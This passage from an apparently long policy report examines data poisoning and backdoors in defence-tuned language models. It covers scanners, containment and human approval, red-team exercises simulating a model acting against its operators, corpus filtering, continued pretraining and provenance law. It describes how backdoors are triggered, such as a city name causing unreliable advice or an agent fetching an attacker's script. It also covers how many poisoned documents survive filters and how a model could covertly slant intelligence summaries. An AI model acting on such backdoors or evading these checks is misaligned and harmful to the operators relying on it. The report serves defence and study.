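| Microsoft's scanner | 270M to 14B | 2 of 47 | Found 41 of 47 |
| Activation matching | 7B to 9B | 4 of 8 | Relevant prompts ranked above chance in all 8 |
| Weight reading | Two models under 400M | No | 14 of 14; 0 of 2 against a prepared attacker |

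*Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest in which people searched for a string that would make a safe model comply with any harmful request. They had not planted the backdoors, but they knew what kind of behavior to look for, whereas a buyer usually would not. Haselhorst and colleagues cite 2025 work on auditing models for hidden behaviors and describe such audits as feasible but labor-intensive.

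### Would they find poison from pretraining?

EdgeRunner 20B is larger than any model in the table whose size is public, and the largest commercial models are far larger. These methods also mostly look for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which is a more basic problem for defense-tuned models. Bullwinkel and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand poisoned examples may memorize them, but a model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among trillions of tokens, then trained for months more, may not reproduce any of them when prompted. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization even for a backdoor they had planted by fine-tuning. The secret prompts and replies that Bouaziz and colleagues planted never appeared in the training data, so even a model that reproduced all of its poisoned training data would not reveal them.

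Comparing a defense-tuned model with the commercial model it came from, the obvious reference, would show little about a backdoor from pretraining, because both models would contain it and behave alike on the trigger. A reference model from another company avoids this problem only if its own corpus was free of the same poison, and many companies train on the same web archive.

An alarm from a good scanner is a reason to stop and investigate, while a clean scan mainly shows that the model has no backdoor of the kinds the scanner can find. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a broader defense. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, so an armed force could use it on an open-weight model but not on one it can reach only through a company's servers.

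### Two proposals for better testing

The research lacks a large test in which one team poisons realistic models and another tries to find the poison without knowing how it was planted. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Miyazono proposes a $250 million government pilot that would do roughly this. A new AI Security Office, led jointly by the Defense and Commerce departments, would pay attacking teams to place harmless but detectable poison in sources of training data, and defending teams to detect and block it. Other attackers would try to break into the AI companies' systems. Miyazono thinks TrojAI is the right idea but is too small and gets too little cooperation from the companies that build the leading models.

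The schedule looks unrealistic. The attacking teams would start work on day 60 and demonstrate poisoning in released models by day 180. In those four months, a company would have to collect the altered data, train a model on it and release the model. Miyazono also writes that there are no known strategies for detecting such attacks, which is too pessimistic given TrojAI and the newer scanners. But the proposal would test whether poison placed outside a company can get past its real filters and remain detectable in its finished model, which laboratory studies can't do.

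CNAS focuses more on what happens if inspection fails. It recommends that national security agencies run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators. The team would have the same access as the model, such as the ability to read and send email, and would try to get past the safeguards and cause harm. CNAS is mainly concerned with models that acquire bad goals by accident, but it notes that many of the same tools apply to deliberate compromise. The exercise doesn't depend on how the model went wrong.

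It also advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers so that they can use one model to check another. This should help against sabotage inside one company, but it would help less against poisoned data on the public web, which both developers could have trained on.

### Limiting what the model can do

Organizations already use some measures to contain models. According to CNAS, systems for intelligence analysis generally have restricted access to data, planning systems can't carry out decisions, and systems for cyber operations run in closed environments under human oversight. These arrangements combine limits on the model's permissions, human approval of its actions, and software that checks an action before it happens.

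Human approval is the hardest to scale. If an agent issues 2,000 commands a day and an officer spends 15 seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours. Fifteen seconds is also little time to spot a command that an attacker designed to look routine. In practice, software would have to select the risky commands, and the officer would review only those.

A check can try to recognize malicious commands or allow only commands on an approved list. The list is better suited to an unknown backdoor because defenders don't have to predict what the attacker wants. But it also restricts useful work, and CNAS expects pressure to relax such restrictions as models improve. For example, a planning model is more valuable when it connects to command systems, and a cyber model is more valuable when it can reach the open internet.

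### An isolated classified network

Running a defense-tuned model on a classified network with no internet connection is a strong form of containment. If the model's pretraining data was poisoned, how much this isolation helps depends on what the attacker planted.

Isolation works well against the agent backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study, because the request for the attacker's script would fail. If failed connections are logged, the attempt would also be much better evidence of a backdoor than most scans could provide. But an attacker could plant a command that needs no outside server. For one test of BAIT, its developers trained a commercial model to respond to a trigger with a command to delete data. Isolation would not stop such a command, but running the model under an account with read-only access would.

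Isolation also makes it harder for an attacker to deliver a rare string as a trigger, but not impossible, because intelligence networks exist partly to take in the adversary's documents and messages. If the trigger is an ordinary place name, the attacker doesn't need to deliver it. Miyazono imagines a model that becomes "incredibly dovish or simply unreliable" when someone mentions a particular city. Once that city is in the news, staff on the isolated network will type its name themselves, and the model will fail just when they need it. Containment can't prevent this, so the organization can only limit the damage by keeping another way to do the work.

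A slanted assessment is worse in one respect, because nobody may notice it. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarize 400 reports on a rival's military exercise, and the model plays down the ones that suggest an attack. The model needs no network access or unauthorized action to do this. The harm comes through its answer, the one thing containment has to let out. The analyst could approve the summary in good faith, since detecting the slant would mean reading many of the reports the model was supposed to save them from reading.

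Analysts may not be an independent check on the model either. Hershkovitz points out that people and models learn from many of the same sources, including Wikipedia, so a false claim planted there could mislead both. An analyst who had read the claim elsewhere might take the model's answer as confirmation.

### What containment adds to an assurance argument

Fine-tuning followed by testing can support a claim such as "the model failed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests like the ones we tried". Containment can instead support a claim such as "whatever the model writes, it cannot change the targeting database". If this second claim is true, it holds for every trigger, including those nobody has thought of, and for models with no record of their training data.

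Engineers can check the second claim with familiar methods because it concerns conventional software. An agent might have only a dozen permitted operations, even though the possible prompts are practically endless. Testers can try each operation, confirm that the system rejects everything else, and trace each rule to the code that enforces it. Safety engineers ask for this sort of evidence, and no one can supply it for the model's weights.

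The claim can still fail. Access controls have bugs, and a model with strong hacking skills might exploit them, though a fixed command planted years earlier probably would not. The argument also covers only the permissions that the engineers examined. If a commander later lets the agent write to the database, the engineers have to redo the argument.

None of this supports a claim that the model's advice is sound. That claim requires evidence about the people who use the model. Hershkovitz recommends war games that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when a model's answers are plausible but unreliable. These games could produce useful numbers, but large samples would be expensive. If 30 analysts working separately all noticed a planted slant, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three.

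## Vetting or replacing the pretraining data

Limiting a model's permissions cannot ensure that its advice is sound, and fine-tuning may leave planted behavior in place. A developer who finds both too weak can vet or replace the pretraining data. Options include filtering a web corpus, starting from a model with public training data, pretraining an existing model further on trusted text, or training a new model on trusted text alone. The best evidence that the effects of such choices last comes from an experiment about dangerous biology, which did not involve poisoning.

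### Removing a subject from the corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that never saw a subject in pretraining would stay ignorant of it when someone later tried to teach it to them. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the whole corpus and removed text related to biological threats before training the others. To measure the models' dangerous knowledge, they used harmless questions as a proxy.

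The filter began with a list of terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed because they contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict version of the filter deleted the rest. A milder version did the same for most of the corpus, but in the last 50 billion tokens it sent the flagged documents to a classifier that assessed meaning and cleared nearly half of them. When the filtered models had to answer without a list of choices, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

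They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, typically failed within several hundred steps.

In a second test, closer to what a defense developer does, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models knew no more about the subject afterward. For comparison, the researchers had also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a form of post-training that scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Ordinary fine-tuning quickly undid the circuit breaking and the knowledge came back, so the post-training had evidently blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it.

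These results are limited evidence about poisoning. The main one is that fine-tuning struggles to add what pretraining left out, whereas a developer worried about poison wants to remove something that pretraining put in. Only the circuit-breaking comparison is relevant to removal, and it concerns a large body of knowledge, while a backdoor may be a single association.

The main result is also a problem for defense developers, because 300 million tokens is the size of the whole defense fine-tuning set assumed earlier. If a commercial company filters out a subject the military needs, such as the biology behind defenses against a germ weapon, fine-tuning on that much data may not restore it.

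Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a commercial model to help write 1,000 further questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no defense worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. Similarly, an intelligence assistant that searches a document store could repeat a falsehood from a report it retrieved, even if its pretraining data contained none.

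The experiment covered one subject and one model size, without instruction tuning. The researchers also say 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data than running more steps.

### Why hidden poison is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had thousands of examples, expert labels for some of them, and a subject with its own vocabulary. The biology material they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has a comparable collection of the poison that an unknown adversary might have written. Hu and colleagues point out that their more effective poison is free-form text, so it has no template for a defender to filter on. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in copies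 of web pages passed the filters almost as often as natural comments did.

How good such a filter must be depends on the size of the attack. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used 500,000 poisoned documents. A common objection is that the filter would have to be nearly perfect, because a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

| Share of poison caught | Documents left | What experiments found at about that number |
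|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2,500 | The 4B agent ran the command in 0.07% of single attempts with the rare string |
| 99.95% | 250 | The agent never ran it, but 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor before fine-tuning |
| 99.98% | 100 | The gibberish backdoor failed |

Against an attacker with only 1,000 documents, a filter that caught 90% would also leave 100. So a mediocre filter is still worth having, since it multiplies the work an attacker must do. (The calculation assumes that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the corpus does not, which has good support only for simple behaviors.)

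False alarms are a relatively small problem. If a filter wrongly deleted 0.1% of a corpus of 10 billion documents, the developer would lose 10 million clean documents and probably wouldn't notice the loss. For comparison, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. It is harder to measure what share of the poison a filter catches. A developer can plant its own poisoned samples and count how many get through, but the result applies only to the kinds of poison it thought to plant.

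Filtering may also work better against some faults than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. They speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it, while a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. By that reasoning, a backdoor should behave like precise knowledge, because the model has to learn a particular association. A general slant toward one government may be more like a tendency and would probably be harder to filter out.

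Computing is not the main obstacle to filtering. The classifier used about 0.83% as many operations as training one of the models. That figure somewhat understates the hardware time needed, since the whole filtering run occupied 80 high-end chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. Training one model would take about 16,000 chip-hours, assuming a plausible rate of 400 trillion operations per second per chip. On that assumption, filtering used nearly a fifth as many chip-hours as training one model, though a developer can reuse the filtered corpus for later models.

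Timing is a bigger obstacle, because filtering helps only models that have not been trained yet. An armed force that downloads Llama 3 can't change the data Meta trained it on, so it has to either persuade a commercial developer to filter its data or pay for a new pretraining run.

### Building on a model with published data

A defense developer could instead choose a base model such as Olmo 3, whose corpus, Dolma 3, anyone can download. Access to the corpus makes misbehavior much easier to investigate. If a tester found that a port's name made the model misbehave, engineers could search the corpus for that name, find the documents responsible, and identify other models trained on them. They could also repeat part of the training without those documents. Banaei and colleagues could run their controlled experiment on OLMo 2 only because its developer had released the data in its original order.

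Publishing a corpus doesn't make its data trustworthy. Almost all the documents available in Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, and their authors are as anonymous as those in an unpublished corpus. Searching the data also requires knowing what to look for, and an attack like Bouaziz and colleagues' leaves no clue in the text. An attacker can also study a published filter and test poisoned documents against it, although Graf and colleagues gained little by rewriting comments to suit the filters.

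Many "open" models don't offer even this. CSIS notes that developers release anything from basic technical information to all the weights, training data and code. Outsiders can trace a behavior back to a training document only if they have the complete release. Llama 3, Mistral 7B and gpt-oss-20b, which underlie three of the defense-tuned models described earlier, came without their pretraining data.

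### Continued pretraining on trusted text

A developer who wants to keep a capable commercial model could resume next-token training on text of known origin to try to overwrite what the model learned from the web. The results so far depend on how much text is used. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, harmless documents inserted early lost at least 79% of their peak effect over a training stage of 50 billion tokens. Smaller amounts did not help in two other studies. A billion tokens had no measurable effect on the secret replies in Bouaziz and colleagues' small models, and in Bouger and colleagues' control, 84 million tokens left every backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B as strong as before.

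SALUTE's continued pretraining used 107 million tokens, close to the bottom of that range. Its developers intended this training to teach the model doctrine and had no reason to expect it to remove the effects of unvetted pretraining data.

A developer could afford the computing needed to train on far more text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. At the rate assumed above, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, or $4,200 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. But the developer would need 467 times as much text as SALUTE used, all of it trustworthy. The returns may also diminish sharply. If the slow decline in Souly and colleagues' German experiment is typical, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens would help no more than going from 1 to 10.

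Long training on a narrow body of text can also make a model forget other things it knows, which could weaken the general ability that was the reason for starting with a commercial model. The developer could protect that ability by mixing in general web text, but then the added data would no longer be trusted. None of the experiments described here measured a known backdoor before and after training on tens of billions of tokens of trusted text.

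### A military model from scratch

Training a separate model on vetted text, which the AI Now Institute favors, is the only one of these options that could allow developers to document the origin of everything the model learned. By the same arithmetic, training an 8-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as Llama 3 would take roughly 520,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $1.3 million in computing. A 405-billion-parameter model would take roughly 26 million chip-hours and cost roughly $66 million, a third of the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies.

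These figures cover one successful run and leave out staff, failed experiments, post-training and the cost of acquiring text. A model of that size would match a commercial model of 2024 at best. Still, a rich country's armed forces could afford to train one, so the cost of computing alone doesn't explain why TRACLM, Defense Llama, SALUTE and EdgeRunner 20B all began with someone else's weights.

Trusted text is much scarcer. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, SALUTE's 107 million tokens would be enough to train a model with about 5 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of TRACLM. EdgeRunner says it has more than 30 billion tokens on military subjects. That would be enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters if all of it were trustworthy, but the company drew some of its records from websites.

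Publishers, libraries and government archives hold much more text, which a developer could license, recording where each file came from. But text from a known source can still be false. An archive of captured enemy documents, for example, would have excellent provenance but contain many deliberate lies. The developer could also expand a small collection by having a commercial model write new text from it, as TRACLM's makers did for their question-and-answer pairs, but that would bring a model with untraced training data back into the training process.

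A model trained this way would probably know less about the world and write worse code than a commercial one. How much this matters depends on the job. A weaker model might sort maintenance reports well, but an analyst who needs a fast reading of foreign news in six languages would notice the difference and might go back to the commercial model.

Even a small model trained on vetted text could serve as the clean reference that Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matching method requires. It would not share a backdoor planted through text on the open web, but it would have to be capable enough to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts.

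| Option | What it can establish | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a web corpus | That recognizable kinds of text are gone | A new pretraining run, unless the commercial developer filters | Poison that looks like ordinary writing |
| Building on published data | Which documents the model learned from | A smaller choice of base models | Who wrote the documents, and why |
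| Continued pretraining | The origin of the added text | Billions of trusted tokens and perhaps some general ability | Whether behavior from the old corpus survives |
| Training from scratch | The origin of all the text | Trusted text on a much larger scale, and lower capability | Falsehoods in trusted sources, and tampering by insiders |

### What the rules require

All four options depend on records, and voluntary official guidance recommends keeping more of them than the law requires. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), with other American and allied agencies, advised organizations to track where their AI training data comes from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. A signature can show that a file is the same one the developer collected, but not that the file was trustworthy when it was collected.

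Some binding laws require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used. Neither law requires a company to identify the author of each page or to document who handled it.

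Both laws also make exceptions for defense. The EU act does not cover AI systems exclusively for military use, and California exempts military systems available only to a federal agency. A defense-tuned model can be exempt even when the commercial model it was built on is not. Its buyer may therefore find a public summary of the web data but nothing on what the defense contractor added.

The Pentagon could require more by contract. CSIS recommended in 2024 that the department at least collect data on where its systems use open models. Such an inventory would not vet any training data, but a military that learned of a backdoor in a popular base model would need one to know which systems to switch off.

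### Screening by country of origin

Checking where a model's developer is based is much simpler than vetting its pretraining data. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" that carry its training and behavior without disclosing its origin. The safety engineers make a similar argument about military models, but they object that nobody can trace what a model learned from, while the chairs object to who trained it.

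According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation covered the data and training of Chinese models as well as their origin. Its recommendations include a standard for where companies get their models, an AI bill of materials (an inventory of the components in an AI product), systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them for federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists these among 12 proposals. None is binding unless Congress or an agency adopts it.

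A supplier's nationality matters because a government with power over the supplier could order it to plant a durable backdoor. A supplier is in a much better position to do this than an outsider.

Fine-tuning can also leave a supplier's political slant in place. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a study of a Ugandan chatbot that its makers fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot still echoed Beijing's preferred narratives about China, and it softened criticism of Uganda's own government. It is unclear from this example whether the slant came from web data or from Alibaba's post-training, and the makers may never have tried to remove it. But SALUTE, which was trained on US military doctrine, also started from a Qwen3 model, so it could have a similar slant.

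A model's nationality is a poor guide to its training data. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, in a joint advisory, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude and GPT, to improve their own. Waight and colleagues' tests of commercial models showed that text also flows from China into American models. An American model therefore isn't necessarily trained only on American data, and a ban on Chinese models would not remove the Pravda network's articles from Common Crawl.

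Even the label can be hard to establish. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had reportedly built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. A bill of materials would reveal the base model if suppliers filled it in honestly. If it also listed datasets, engineers could check whether two apparently independent models were trained on the same web crawl.

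Changing suppliers can be quick. Vincent reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Such a move changes who could have tampered with the weights, but if both suppliers trained on the public web, the new model may have learned from many of the same pages.
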